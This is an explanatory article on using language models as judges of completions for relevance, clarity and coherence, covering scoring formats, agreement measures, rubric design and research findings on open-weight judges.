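# Using language models to rank completions for relevance, clarity and coherence, and how far open-weight judges can do it

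## What a language-model judge is

A language-model judge is a language model used to evaluate texts. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The texts being judged are usually completions, which are a model's replies to prompts. Developers use these judges to assess qualities such as clarity or coherence when they have no answer key and it is impractical to have people read everything.

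*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which three judges received the same pair of completions. The prompt asked what the central dogma of molecular biology is, which processes it involves and who named it. Both completions explained that genetic information passes from DNA to RNA to proteins, listed the two processes, and credited Francis Crick with the name. They differed only in that one completion's list repeated each process in different words without adding information, so a reader had to read four items to learn about two processes.

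The judge's instructions were to be impartial, to consider factors such as relevance, accuracy, depth and level of detail, to ignore length and order, and to explain its choice briefly before naming the better completion or declaring a tie. OpenAI's GPT-4 picked the shorter completion and cited the redundancy in the other. OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude-v1 picked the padded one, and both cited its greater detail as a strength.

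Here, "judge" means the model together with its prompt, since changing either can change the verdict. A criterion is one quality to be judged, such as clarity. The 2023 instruction mixed several criteria into one overall verdict, which Zheng and colleagues themselves list as a limitation. A rubric is a set of written instructions that state what each score or preference on a criterion requires. For example, a rubric for clarity might reserve the top score for completions in which every sentence adds something, so the padded list would lose for a stated reason.

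The central-dogma case was a pairwise comparison, in which the judge sees two completions and chooses the better one. *JudgeStealer* (2026), a paper on extracting judging ability from models, describes two other forms. In pointwise scoring, the judge scores each completion separately, and in listwise ranking, it orders a whole set from best to worst. Ten completions need only ten pointwise scores, but comparing every pair takes 45 judgments. However, Zheng and colleagues warn that pointwise scores can miss small differences between completions and are likely to change more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes. In all three forms, the prompt can also include a reference answer, a text known to be good or correct, for the judge to compare against.

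Reward models are closely related to judges. Developers train a reward model on examples of preferred and rejected completions so that it outputs a single number for any new completion. It usually gives no explanation, and its training data fix its criteria. A prompted judge takes its criteria from the prompt, so the same model can assess relevance with one prompt and coherence with another.

### From word overlap to judges

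For years, most automatic evaluation of text relied on word-overlap metrics such as BLEU, from machine translation, and ROUGE, from summarisation. These score how many words and short phrases a text shares with a human-written reference. This works tolerably when good outputs resemble one another, but two excellent travel posts about Hawaii may have hardly a phrase in common, while a scrambled copy of the reference would still match all of its words. These metrics also require someone to write the references.

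*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4 as a judge with ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words. It used SummEval, a collection of machine-written news summaries with human ratings for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. ROUGE-1 had an average rank correlation of 0.192 with the human ratings, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. GPT-4, with no reference summary, reached 0.514. On coherence alone, the figures were 0.167 and 0.582. But UniEval, a smaller model built for evaluation, had already reached an average of 0.474, so most of the improvement over word counting predates GPT-4. The main advantage of the prompted judge was that a new criterion needed only a new paragraph of instructions.

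The G-Eval procedure is simple. The prompt describes the task and defines the criterion; for coherence, the definition asks for a summary that builds from sentence to sentence instead of heaping up related facts. The model then writes its own list of evaluation steps, and with those steps in view it fills in a form with a score from 1 to 5. Liu and colleagues noticed that models gave whole numbers and often settled on the same one, typically 3, which left many summaries tied. They therefore averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model assigned to it:

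score = Σ p(sᵢ) × sᵢ

If a judge assigns a probability of 0.6 to a score of 3 and 0.4 to a score of 4 for a summary, it returns the weighted average, 3.4, which distinguishes that summary from one that scores 3.1.

Zheng and colleagues extended the idea from summaries to chat. Their MT-Bench consists of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, from writing to mathematics. Six models answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, voted on which completions were better. On the first turn, with ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with a human vote 85% of the time, and two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. This result did much to get language models accepted as judges. Counting ties lowers the figures to 66% and 63%. Agreement also ranged from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones, so the easy pairs raised the average.

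### What people use judges for

Language-model judges were first used to compare models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the base model LLaMA-13B scored 47.0 and Vicuna-13B, a version trained further on conversations, scored 52.1. GPT-4 marked their MT-Bench completions out of 10 and gave them 2.61 and 6.39, a difference that people who had chatted with both would recognise. But such a score measures something narrower than ability. In the same experiments, training the smaller LLaMA-7B on only about 3,000 selected conversations mostly taught it a style that GPT-4 rated highly. Its score from GPT-4 rose from 2.74 to 5.95, while its MMLU score rose only from 35.2 to 37.3.

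Judges also filter training data. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) describes a German-language project in which a language model scored 500,000 web documents for coherence, information value and educational quality. Small models then learned to predict those scores, and the coherence subset kept only documents with the top score. Projects often use small models this way because running a large judge on every document costs too much. In *Edu-QuRating*, Garrod, Ince and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini compare pairs from a sample of 200,000 educational documents. They then trained smaller models on its choices and used the result to score 322 million documents. The best of these models matched GPT-4.1-mini on 91.7% of new comparisons. In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) used models of at most 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to annotate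 more than three billion documents. *FineInstructions* (2026) filtered synthetic question-and-answer pairs with a ready-made judge of 3.8 billion parameters, which rated relevance on a five-point rubric, and kept only pairs that scored 4 or 5.

A judge can improve a model's output without any training. In a method called best-of-N, the model writes several completions to one prompt and the user sees the one the judge scores highest. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on medical and scientific questions with two open-weight judges. Choosing among 4 completions raised the mean score by 7.8 points over a single completion, and choosing among 40 raised it by 17.2. The final scores came from another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, which is a larger model from the same family as one of the two judges. The gains therefore show that the smaller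 judges pick completions that a stronger judge scores highly, and human readers might see a smaller improvement.

The most demanding use is as a source of reward in training. Here the judge checks a completion against each criterion in a rubric, and each criterion k carries a weight wₖ for its importance. The reward is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total of the positive weights:

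r = Σ wₖ × [criterion k met] / Σ max(wₖ, 0)

The bracket equals 1 when the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 otherwise. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, a completion that meets the first and last criteria gets a reward of 0.7. A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault and lowers the reward when the judge marks it as met.

In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the model being trained wrote eight completions to each prompt, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely. If all eight rewards were equal, the model learned nothing from them. Partly because a finer scale produces fewer ties, scoring each criterion from 0 to 10 led to better models than true-or-false verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons, although the scores were not consistently more accurate. This majority is modest, but it suggests that the most accurate judge is not necessarily the best one for training.

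### Taste and correctness

Some completions are either right or wrong. Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare two answers to a problem about the total price of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. The correct total is $280, but one completion gave $115 and the other $295. GPT-4 judged $295 correct after making an addition error that produced the same total, although it answered $280 when asked only the question. A calculator would have given the right total, and a reference answer also helps the judge. On a small set of mathematics comparisons, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt, and in 3 of 20 when it was shown a reference answer it had worked out separately.

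Clarity, relevance and coherence cannot be calculated. The standard is human opinion, and people differ. A judge that is good at assessing these qualities is not necessarily good at assessing correctness, or vice versa. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, where the labels record human preference, and on JudgeBench, where they record objective correctness. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench.

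### Measuring agreement

Human opinion is the standard for judges, so most evidence about them is a measure of how closely they agree with people. The same verdicts can look strong or weak depending on which measure a paper reports.

Raw agreement is the share of items on which the judge and a person give the same label. It is easy to understand, but chance can inflate it, because two raters who both guess will still agree some of the time.

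Cohen's kappa subtracts that luck. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each rater uses each label, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Suppose a judge and a person compare 100 pairs, each choosing the first completion in half of them and the second in the other half, and they agree on 80. They would be expected to agree on 50 by chance, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. If both instead chose the first completion 90% of the time, they would be expected to agree on 82 by chance, and agreeing on 80 would give a kappa of about −0.11, slightly worse than chance.

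Ties complicate the comparison between raw agreement and kappa. Norman and colleagues found that raw agreement on MT-Bench was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa for every judge they tested. They report labels so balanced that chance agreement alone could hardly explain the gap. Part of it probably comes from ties, which their raw agreement figure excludes.

Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, by comparing the observed disagreement with the disagreement that chance would produce. It works with more than two raters and can take account of the order of scores, so that on a five-point scale a 4 against a 5 counts as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 is what random scoring would give, and a negative value means that the raters disagree systematically. Human raters can come close to zero. Liu and colleagues cite an alpha of 0.07 among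 people who compared human-written with model-written summaries.

Rank correlation compares the order of the items, not their scores. Kendall's tau is the share of item pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so it runs from −1 to 1. Spearman's rho is based on how far each item's rank differs between the two lists. If a judge ranks four completions as a person would except for swapping the top two, tau is 0.67 and rho is 0.8. A judge that marks everything one point too low still gets a perfect rank correlation. This is fine when the judge is used to pick the best completion, but misleading when it is used to keep every completion that scores above a 4.

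### Why someone would want an open judge

GPT-4 and Claude are closed models, which customers can use only through the owner's service. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run or retrain it within the terms of its licence. On some tests, open-weight models now judge nearly as well as the best closed ones.

The obvious reason to use an open-weight judge is cost. Norman and colleagues list April 2026 prices for a million input tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $5 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss 120B cost $0.15. If the 322 million documents in the Edu-QuRating project averaged 512 tokens each, reading them all once would cost about $825,000 with Claude and $25,000 with GPT-oss. Open-weight models are not always cheaper, though, since the closed GPT-4o-mini also cost $0.15.

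Privacy can be a stronger reason than price to use an open-weight judge. A hospital that wants to check the clarity of its letters to patients can run one on its own machines, without sending the letters to another company.

The owner of a closed model can revise or withdraw it at any time. Zheng and colleagues note that their printed examples came from one dated version of GPT-4 and that later versions may not reproduce them. If the judge changes while a team is tracking the clarity of its chatbot over a year, the team cannot tell whether the chatbot improved or the judge became more lenient. Downloaded parameters stay the same, although a judge that samples its words at random can still vary from one run to the next.

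Finally, users can inspect an open model's output probabilities and its activations. Only some closed services provide the probabilities. Liu and colleagues could not get them for GPT-4's scores, so they ran each judgement 20 times and counted how often each score appeared. Garrod and colleagues were able to read them from GPT-4.1-mini. Activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer, are generally unavailable without the model's parameters.

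A judge's activations can be useful because they can contain information about quality that is missing from its scores. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) asked Google's open-weight Gemma 3 to score news summaries for fluency. Its scores had an alpha of −0.42 with expert ratings, while a simple classifier that read the model's activations reached 0.56 on the same summaries. The classifier had the advantage of being trained on expert ratings, but a similar classifier given only the judge's output did less well.

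## Defining relevance, clarity and coherence so that they can be judged

Much of the evidence on judging criteria separately comes from SummEval, the collection of news summaries that Fabbri and colleagues published in 2021 and on which Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4. It contains 1,600 summaries, produced by 16 summarisation programs from the same 100 articles. Three experts with a background in summarisation research and five crowd workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk scored every summary from 1 to 5 on each of four criteria.

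Coherence means that a summary is well organised and builds from sentence to sentence. Relevance means that it contains the important content of the article without repetition or padding. Consistency means that it agrees factually with the article, and fluency means that its individual sentences are well formed.

Haldar and colleagues reprint a summary that fails in several ways. The source article reported that Paul Merson, a football columnist, had mocked the Tottenham midfielder Andros Townsend for playing only the last seven minutes of a match. In the summary, Merson came on with seven minutes left, and the text ended with a stray invitation to click for Arsenal news. All three experts gave the summary 1 for consistency. They gave it 2, 1 and 1 for coherence, and 2, 1 and 2 for relevance. They disagreed most on fluency, which sounds like the simplest of the four criteria, with scores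 of 4, 2 and 3.

These definitions need some adapting for chat completions. A summary selects from an article, whereas a completion responds to a prompt. A completion is therefore relevant if it deals with what the user asked and everything in it helps to do so. The definition of coherence stays almost the same. A completion is coherent if its sentences come in an order the reader can follow and each connects with what came before.

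Clarity is not one of SummEval's criteria, but a reasonable working definition is that the intended reader can tell what each statement means on first reading. A grammatical sentence full of unexplained jargon is fluent but unclear to a newcomer. If each step of a recipe is clear but the steps are in the wrong order, the recipe lacks coherence.

### Experts and crowd workers

The experts and the crowd workers had the same instructions but used them differently. To test whether each group distinguished between the four criteria, Haldar and colleagues computed Krippendorff's alpha between pairs of criteria, treating the two sets of scores as if they came from two raters. Among the crowd workers, alpha ranged from 0.36 to 0.57 across the pairs and averaged 0.45. Summaries that scored well on relevance also tended to score well on fluency, which suggests that the workers largely failed to separate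 the criteria.

The experts' average correlation was 0.05. Their coherence scores correlated with their relevance scores (0.52) and their consistency scores with their fluency scores (0.43), while the other four correlations were slightly negative.

Alpha probably exaggerates this contrast, because it also falls when one criterion is scored higher than another overall. The experts gave about 90% of summaries a 4 or 5 for consistency and for fluency but only about half for coherence, and that difference alone lowers the alpha between coherence and the other two. The crowd workers' most common score was 4 on every criterion. Still, Fabbri and colleagues had reached the same conclusion from correlations, which ignore these overall differences.

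The crowd workers agreed with one another more (alpha 0.49) than the experts did in their first round (0.41), so they were not simply guessing. The experts reached 0.71 only after a second round in which they corrected their ratings. But the crowd's median coherence score had an alpha of only 0.02 with the experts' median. Raters can agree with each other reasonably well while measuring something other than the criterion they were given, so a team that collects its own human ratings should check both whether its raters agree and whether they separate the criteria.

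### How closely judges match the experts

Haldar and colleagues had two open-weight models, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, score the summaries. Each has about 27 billion parameters. Every prompt covered one criterion and included SummEval's definition and a five-level rubric. On a test set of 320 summaries, the alphas with the experts' median score were 0.48 and 0.52 for relevance, and 0.50 and 0.59 for coherence. The results on all 1,600 summaries were similar, and they allow a comparison with people:

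| Criterion | Gemma 3 | Qwen 3.5 | Crowd workers | One expert against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Relevance | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Consistency | 0.65 | 0.55 | −0.35 | 0.75 |
| Fluency | −0.38 | −0.19 | −0.39 | 0.57 |

The last column compares each expert with the median of the other two and averages the three results. Both judges come close to that level on coherence and exceed it on relevance. This doesn't show that they assess relevance better than an expert, because they were compared with the median of all three experts, which is steadier than the median of two and therefore easier to match. The experts agreed least about relevance (0.42), presumably because they had different views of what was important in an article, and better prompting of the judge cannot remove that disagreement.

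The judges also distinguished between the criteria about as much as the experts did, with average alphas between criteria of 0.10 and 0.06, but they grouped the criteria differently. The alpha between coherence and fluency scores was 0.53 for Gemma and −0.17 for the experts.

The negative results for fluency mostly reflect where the judges placed their scores on the scale. The experts' median fluency score was 5 for 86% of the summaries, so a judge that always answered 5 would have matched them 86% of the time. Gemma matched them on 13% and Qwen on 25%, usually because they scored lower. Both ordered the summaries better than these match rates suggest, with a Kendall's tau of 0.25 for Gemma and 0.30 for Qwen. When the researchers fitted a conversion from each judge's scores to the experts' scale, without changing the order, alpha on the test summaries rose to about 0.29 for both.

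The wording of the rubric may explain part of the gap. SummEval's definition of fluency counts capitalisation errors as faults, and the top score in the judges' rubric required text with no formatting problems, but the summaries in the dataset are all in lower case. The experts evidently did not penalise this, while the judges may have applied the definition literally. Haldar and colleagues mention their rubric as a possible cause but did not test another wording. Rubric writers can avoid this problem by checking for faults that every text in the collection shares and stating whether they count.

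### Does the criterion matter more than the judge?

In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) argue that it does. They had four judges (GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Mistral Small 3.1) score 240 SummEval summaries. They then used conformal prediction instead of measuring agreement. This method turns each score into a set of plausible human scores.

The method works as follows. For one judge and one criterion, take half the summaries and record how far the judge's score was from the rounded average of the human scores. Find the error q that is large enough to cover at least 90% of these cases, with a small correction for sample size. For each new summary with judge score ŷ, the prediction set is then every score within q of it:

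C = { y from 1 to 5 : |ŷ − y| ≤ q }

If q is 1 and the judge gives a 3, the set is 2, 3 and 4. Over many summaries, the set should contain the human score at least 90% of the time. Narrow sets are more useful, since a set of all five scores meets this guarantee without ruling out any score.

The sets contained on average 2.8 to 3.2 scores for relevance, 3.0 to 4.5 for coherence, 4.5 to 5.0 for consistency and 4.8 to 5.0 for fluency, depending on the judge. Gupta and Kumar conclude that the criterion matters more than the judge, and that the width of a set shows how far to trust the judge on an individual summary.

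The second conclusion does not follow from the method. For a fixed q, the width of a set is

width = min(5, ŷ + q) − max(1, ŷ − q) + 1

and the only thing in this formula that varies from one summary to the next is the judge's score. With q at 1, a summary that scores 3 gets a set of three, and one that scores 5 gets a set of two, because the scale has no 6. Two summaries with the same score always get the same width, even if one is easy to assess and the other is hard.

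Gupta and Kumar report a rank correlation of 0.58 between width and error, pooled over all judges and criteria. Each combination of judge and criterion has its own q, which is larger where the errors are larger, so much of the correlation comes from comparing different criteria, such as fluency and relevance. Within a single criterion it drops to 0.34 for consistency, 0.16 for coherence, 0.15 for fluency and −0.01 for relevance. They also found that different judges tended to have wide sets for the same summaries, which they took as a sign that those summaries were hard. But two judges that both give a summary 5 will tend to have narrow sets for it, so the judges may agree on width only because they agree on scores.

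The conclusion about criteria is sounder, because average width reflects the size of a judge's errors, but it still needs qualifying. The result for coherence depended heavily on the judge. Because scores are whole numbers, q moves in whole steps, and small changes can have large effects. For example, GPT-4o-mini's average set for coherence shrank from 4.5 scores to 3.0 when the target fell from 90% to 80%. A constant error also widens the sets. A judge that ranked everything perfectly but scored it two points too low would look unreliable, although adding two points to each score would fix the error. This may account for much of the result on fluency, where human scores cluster at the top.

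Gupta and Kumar's results for consistency conflict with those of Haldar and colleagues, whose judges did comparatively well on it. Haldar and colleagues used newer models and defined the criterion in their prompts. Gupta and Kumar gave only its name, and a judge could take "consistency" to mean an even style. A criterion that one team finds unreliable may work for another with a different model and a proper definition, so each team has to test the criteria it uses.

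### Perceiving a quality and weighing it

Even with good definitions, judges can disagree about which completion is better. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of disagreement. Two judges may perceive the completions differently, so that one finds the first clearer and the other finds the second clearer. They may also perceive the same differences but weigh them differently, as when one judge prioritizes detail and the other brevity.

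The researchers gathered 50,013 pairs of completions from 17 public datasets and had 21 models choose the better one in each pair. In separate prompts, the models also compared the completions on 87 attributes, including relevance, clarity and coherence. The model answered each attribute question twice, with the order of the completions swapped the second time, and its answer counted only if it picked the same completion both times. This took 182.7 million calls.

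In one pair, about home workouts, 8 judges preferred completion A and 11 preferred B, but they agreed on specificity and insight. All 19 rated B more specific, and all 18 that gave a stable answer rated A more insightful.

Across the collection, judges that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons, compared with 91.9% when they chose the same winner. Random answers would agree half the time. These figures leave out two small models that picked the second completion about 80% of the time. With all 21 judges the first figure is 83.6%, and it varies widely between attributes:

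| Attribute | Agreement when judges chose the same winner | Agreement when they chose different winners |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| Relevance | 92.8% | 79.2% |
| Coherence | 90.9% | 78.0% |
| Clarity | 85.0% | 70.1% |
| Final-answer correctness | 91.9% | 66.0% |
| Factual accuracy | 86.9% | 64.2% |

Judges that disagreed about the winner often disagreed about correctness as well. In those cases, the disagreement comes at least partly from differences in perception, and where the facts can be checked, one of the two judges is wrong.

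The 85.9% also depends on discarding unstable answers. When two judges chose different winners, both gave a stable answer on only 22% of the attribute comparisons. If each question is asked once, agreement falls to 69.5%. If unstable answers count as a third category, kappa is 0.43 for the attributes and 0.49 for the overall choice, so the judges agree less about attributes than about winners. The results therefore support only the narrower finding that when two judges both detect a clear difference, they usually detect the same one.

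People can show the same pattern, seeing the same qualities in two texts but preferring different ones. Cao and colleagues asked seven raters about 21 pairs on which the models had disagreed. The raters agreed on the winner in 57.6% of comparisons and on the attributes in 92.8%. The study cannot show how common this pattern is, because the researchers picked pairs with easily visible differences and asked about only two or three attributes for each.

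To study weighing, the researchers fitted a formula that predicts each judge's choice of winner from its attribute answers:

P(A wins) = σ(b + Σ wₖ × dₖ)

Here dₖ is 1 if the judge found more of attribute k in completion A, −1 if it found more in B, and 0 if it gave no stable answer. The weight wₖ measures how strongly that attribute predicts the choice, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability. The formula describes a judge's behaviour and need not match the computation inside the model.

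Each judge's weights were stable, with reliabilities of 0.91 to 0.99 between halves of the data, but the average correlation between different judges' weights was only 0.61. When the researchers fitted all the judges to the same attribute answers, Google's Gemma 4 31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and its older Gemma 3 27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. The weights do not explain all the disagreement between judges. Pairs of judges that agreed on every attribute they could both assess, with at least 20 such attributes, still chose different winners 14.5% of the time.

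The weighting also differs between preference datasets. Choosing the more verbose completion matched the labels 79% of the time in Nectar, a set of AI preferences, and 27% of the time in PPE Best-of-K, which takes its labels from benchmarks. A prompt that asks which completion is "better" leaves the weighting to the model. To control the weighting, a developer can ask about each criterion separately and combine the answers, or refit the weights to examples labelled by the standard the judge should follow.

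### The evidence on clarity

The evidence on clarity is thinner than that on relevance or coherence. SummEval has no clarity scores, so it has no expert agreement figure for clarity to set beside those above. Cao and colleagues' results are the closest substitute, but they measure whether judges agree with one another, and judges can all make the same mistake.

By that measure, clarity is the hardest of the three to judge. Judges agreed less about it than about relevance or coherence, whether or not they had chosen the same winner. This is plausible because the definition of clarity depends on the intended reader. An explanation that is clear to a nurse may be obscure to a patient, and if the prompt does not say who the reader is, each judge has to assume one.

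The completion that the judge picked as clearer was also the one labelled as preferred in the dataset about 71% of the time. The labels come from a mixture of people, AI models and benchmarks, and they record which completion was better overall, so they cannot show that the judge was right about clarity.

The drop in agreement from 85.0% to 70.1% could have two causes. Clarity may help decide the winner, so judges that disagree about clarity would disagree about the winner more often. Or a judge's overall preference may come first and lead it to rate the preferred completion as clearer. The attribute questions were in separate prompts, which makes the second explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

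### When one criterion spills into another

Researchers in educational measurement call this second possibility a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression influences the scores for individual qualities. It is hard to measure because a skilled writer tends to be both clear and coherent, so the scores should correlate somewhat even without it.

One way around the problem is to damage a text in a single respect and see which scores fall. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) did this with 1,000 texts and 18 kinds of damage in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (NLG stands for natural language generation). They asked GPT-3.5 to score each text before and after the damage on criteria that included coherence, readability and simplicity. The last two are the closest to clarity.

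GPT-3.5 did poorly. Reversing the order of the sentences in a short summary makes it less coherent, but changes to sentence order lowered the coherence score by only 0.15 points on average. Changing the facts so that they contradicted the source lowered the coherence score by 2.91 points and the readability score by 2.95, although a false sentence can be easy to read. Spelling mistakes lowered the simplicity score by 1.30 points.

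GPT-4 was better at detecting relevant damage but worse at keeping unrelated scores unchanged. Prometheus, an open judge built on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, did worst at both. More detailed definitions barely changed GPT-3.5's behaviour, and instructions to consider only the stated criterion brought slight and unstable improvements. People benefited more from the detail. With the fullest definitions, 94.4% of their judgements about which criteria the damage should affect matched the researchers' intentions.

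These models are old, so their figures should not be applied to current judges. The newer models that Haldar and colleagues tested separated the criteria much more as experts do. The test is still useful because it needs no human ratings and shows directly whether a judge responds to the right fault.

More recently, in *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judges score 977 Brazilian school essays on five competencies. A statistical model predicted each score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the competency. Sunkavalli then measured halo as the correlation between the parts of the scores that the statistical model did not predict. This correlation averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges.

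We don't yet know whether the judges show a stronger halo effect than trained human raters. The planned comparison suggested that they do, but the human figures came from different essays, in English, with different criteria. Sunkavalli therefore had the judges score two of the English essay sets on the same traits as the human raters. This time the judges showed less halo than the humans. Their median was 0.19 in one set, where the two human raters had 0.36 and 0.47, and 0.37 in the other, where the human raters had 0.53 and 0.59. But the human raters' figures had been between 0.00 and 0.26 when they were analysed alone, so the measure depends heavily on who else is in the analysis. Sunkavalli leaves the question open until someone repeats the comparison under a plan fixed in advance.

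When six of the cheaper judges scored each competency in a separate call, median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved. This takes five calls per essay instead of one. The extra calls are probably worthwhile for a team that needs separate scores for relevance, clarity and coherence, but a team that will only add the scores together has less reason to make them.

### A rubric for coherence

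Judging each criterion in a separate call does not help if the instructions for one criterion include another. The coherence prompt that Haldar and colleagues used included a step to check whether the summary covered the article's key points, which is part of relevance. A rubric should therefore list what to ignore as well as what to assess.

For coherence, the instructions could read: "Score only the order of the sentences and the connections between them. Ignore factual errors, grammar, length and whether the text answers the prompt." The table shows a scale for these instructions next to the labels that Gupta and Kumar used for every criterion.

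| Score | Vague version | Usable version |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Excellent | Each sentence follows from what came before, and the reader never has to go back |
| 4 | Good | One connection is missing or awkward, but the reader can supply it without going back |
| 3 | Fair | The reader has to go back once, or several connections are missing |
| 2 | Poor | The reader has to go back more than once but can still recover the main thread |
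| 1 | Very poor | There is no main thread, and shuffling the sentences would make the text no worse |

One of the texts that Hu and colleagues damaged shows the difference. The original summary begins with Josh wanting a tablet but being unable to choose a brand, then gives his friend Brian's advice that other brands are better than Apple, and ends with Josh planning to call Brian about it. The damaged version reverses the order of the sentences. The reader learns that Josh will call Brian about "it" without knowing what "it" is, then gets Brian's advice about brands and a cheaper Samsung tablet without knowing what prompted it, and finds out only at the end that Josh wants a tablet and cannot choose a brand.

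Under the vague version, one judge could call this good because every sentence is well written, another could call it poor, and both would be following the rules. Under the usable version it scores 2, because the reader has to go back twice but can work out the story. The original would still score 5 if it had several spelling mistakes.

The scale suits texts of a few paragraphs. A text of several pages will almost inevitably contain one or two lapses, so the rubric would have to use the share of paragraphs with a lapse instead of the number of lapses. The clarity rubric also needs a line naming the intended reader, such as "an adult with no medical training".

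A precise rubric can still fail because the judge may ignore the detail in its definitions, as GPT-3.5 mostly did. A quick check is to take about 20 coherent completions and make two copies of each, one with the sentences shuffled and one with spelling mistakes. The coherence scores should fall clearly for the shuffled copies and hardly change for the misspelt ones. If both fall by the same amount, the judge is scoring general quality rather than coherence.

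## Asking for a score, a choice between two, or a ranked list

A rubric defines what the judge should look for, but the developer has to decide how many completions to show the judge at once and what kind of answer to ask for. A hospital, for example, might want to know how clearly its chatbot explains medicines to patients.

### Scoring one completion at a time

For pointwise scoring, the prompt contains one completion and a scale:

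> Rate how clear this text is to an adult with no medical training. Ignore its length and any factual errors. 5: the reader understands every sentence on first reading. 3: the reader must reread or guess at a few sentences. 1: the reader cannot follow most of the text. Use 4 and 2 for cases in between. Answer with one number. Text: {completion}

A program sends this prompt once per completion, reads the numbers and sorts the completions by them. A prompt about relevance would also need the patient's question.

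Scores suit tasks that need a fixed standard. The hospital can require at least a 4, and the judge can give every explanation a low score if all of them are unclear. The hospital can also add new completions to the ranking without rescoring the old ones.

The main weakness of scores is that they are coarse. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score replies to 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The scale ran from 0 to 100, but GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave two replies to the same prompt the same score 67% of the time.

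Such ties do the most harm when the judge has to pick the best of several replies. GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.47 with the dataset's reference scores across all replies, but at only 0.27 among replies to the same prompt. Much of the higher correlation came from prompts whose replies were all good or all bad. Picking the top-scoring reply out of four gave only 21% of the improvement over a random choice that a perfect judge would have given.

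Scores can also change from run to run and bunch near the top of the scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports both problems in 12 judges that scored responses without a reference answer.

### Reading the probabilities behind a score

The weighted average from G-Eval, also called the expected score, recovers much of the lost detail. To compute it, a program runs the prompt up to the point where the score should appear and reads the probabilities of the tokens 1 to 5. It then divides each probability by the sum of the five, because other tokens also have some probability.

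If the probabilities are 0.2 for a 3, 0.5 for a 4 and 0.3 for a 5, the expected score is

0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.1

A second explanation with probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 gets 3.7. The most likely score for both is 4, so a program that read only that score would report a tie. *TrustJudge* (2025) identifies this loss of information as a main cause of inconsistent scores.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared averaging over the probabilities of a judge's possible answers with taking its most likely answer. It tested four judges, GPT-4o and three open-weight models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, on MT-Bench and on RewardBench, a larger collection of completion pairs with one of each pair marked as better. Averaging was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons.

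The improvement comes almost entirely from breaking ties. On RewardBench, Llama 3.1 8B gave both completions the same most likely score in 35% of pairs, and the right completion had the higher expected score in 69% of those. Since a tie counts as half right, breaking these ties accounts for nearly all of the 7.1 points that expected scores added to the model's accuracy.

Using a finer scale is a less reliable way to reduce ties. When Wang and colleagues went from 9 points to 99, ties between most likely scores fell from 35% to 24% for Llama but rose from 17% to 20% for GPT-4o. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) tested five scales, from 1–3 to 1–100, on several tasks including SummEval. Each scale was best for at least one of 30 combinations of judge and dataset, so developers should test several scales on a labelled sample of their own texts before choosing one. Scales that stop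 before 10 have a practical advantage because some models write 10 as two tokens, in which case the probability of the token 1 covers both a 1 and a 10.

Many closed services withhold token probabilities. Averaging 20 answers, as G-Eval did with GPT-4, is a less precise way to estimate the expected score. In the example above, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.7, so such an average would typically miss the expected score by about 0.16 (0.7 divided by √20). With errors of that size, two explanations with expected scores of 4.1 and 4.0 would be ranked in the wrong order about 30% of the time.

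### Choosing the better of two

In a pairwise comparison, the judge needs no scale:

> Two texts answer the same question. Which is easier for an adult with no medical training to understand? Ignore length and factual errors. Answer A or B. Question: {question} Text A: {first completion} Text B: {second completion}

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) uses a similar prompt for school texts, in which the judge acts as a school teacher and chooses the text that is easier for students to understand. The human raters' instructions use the same wording, which makes it fairer to compare the judge with them.

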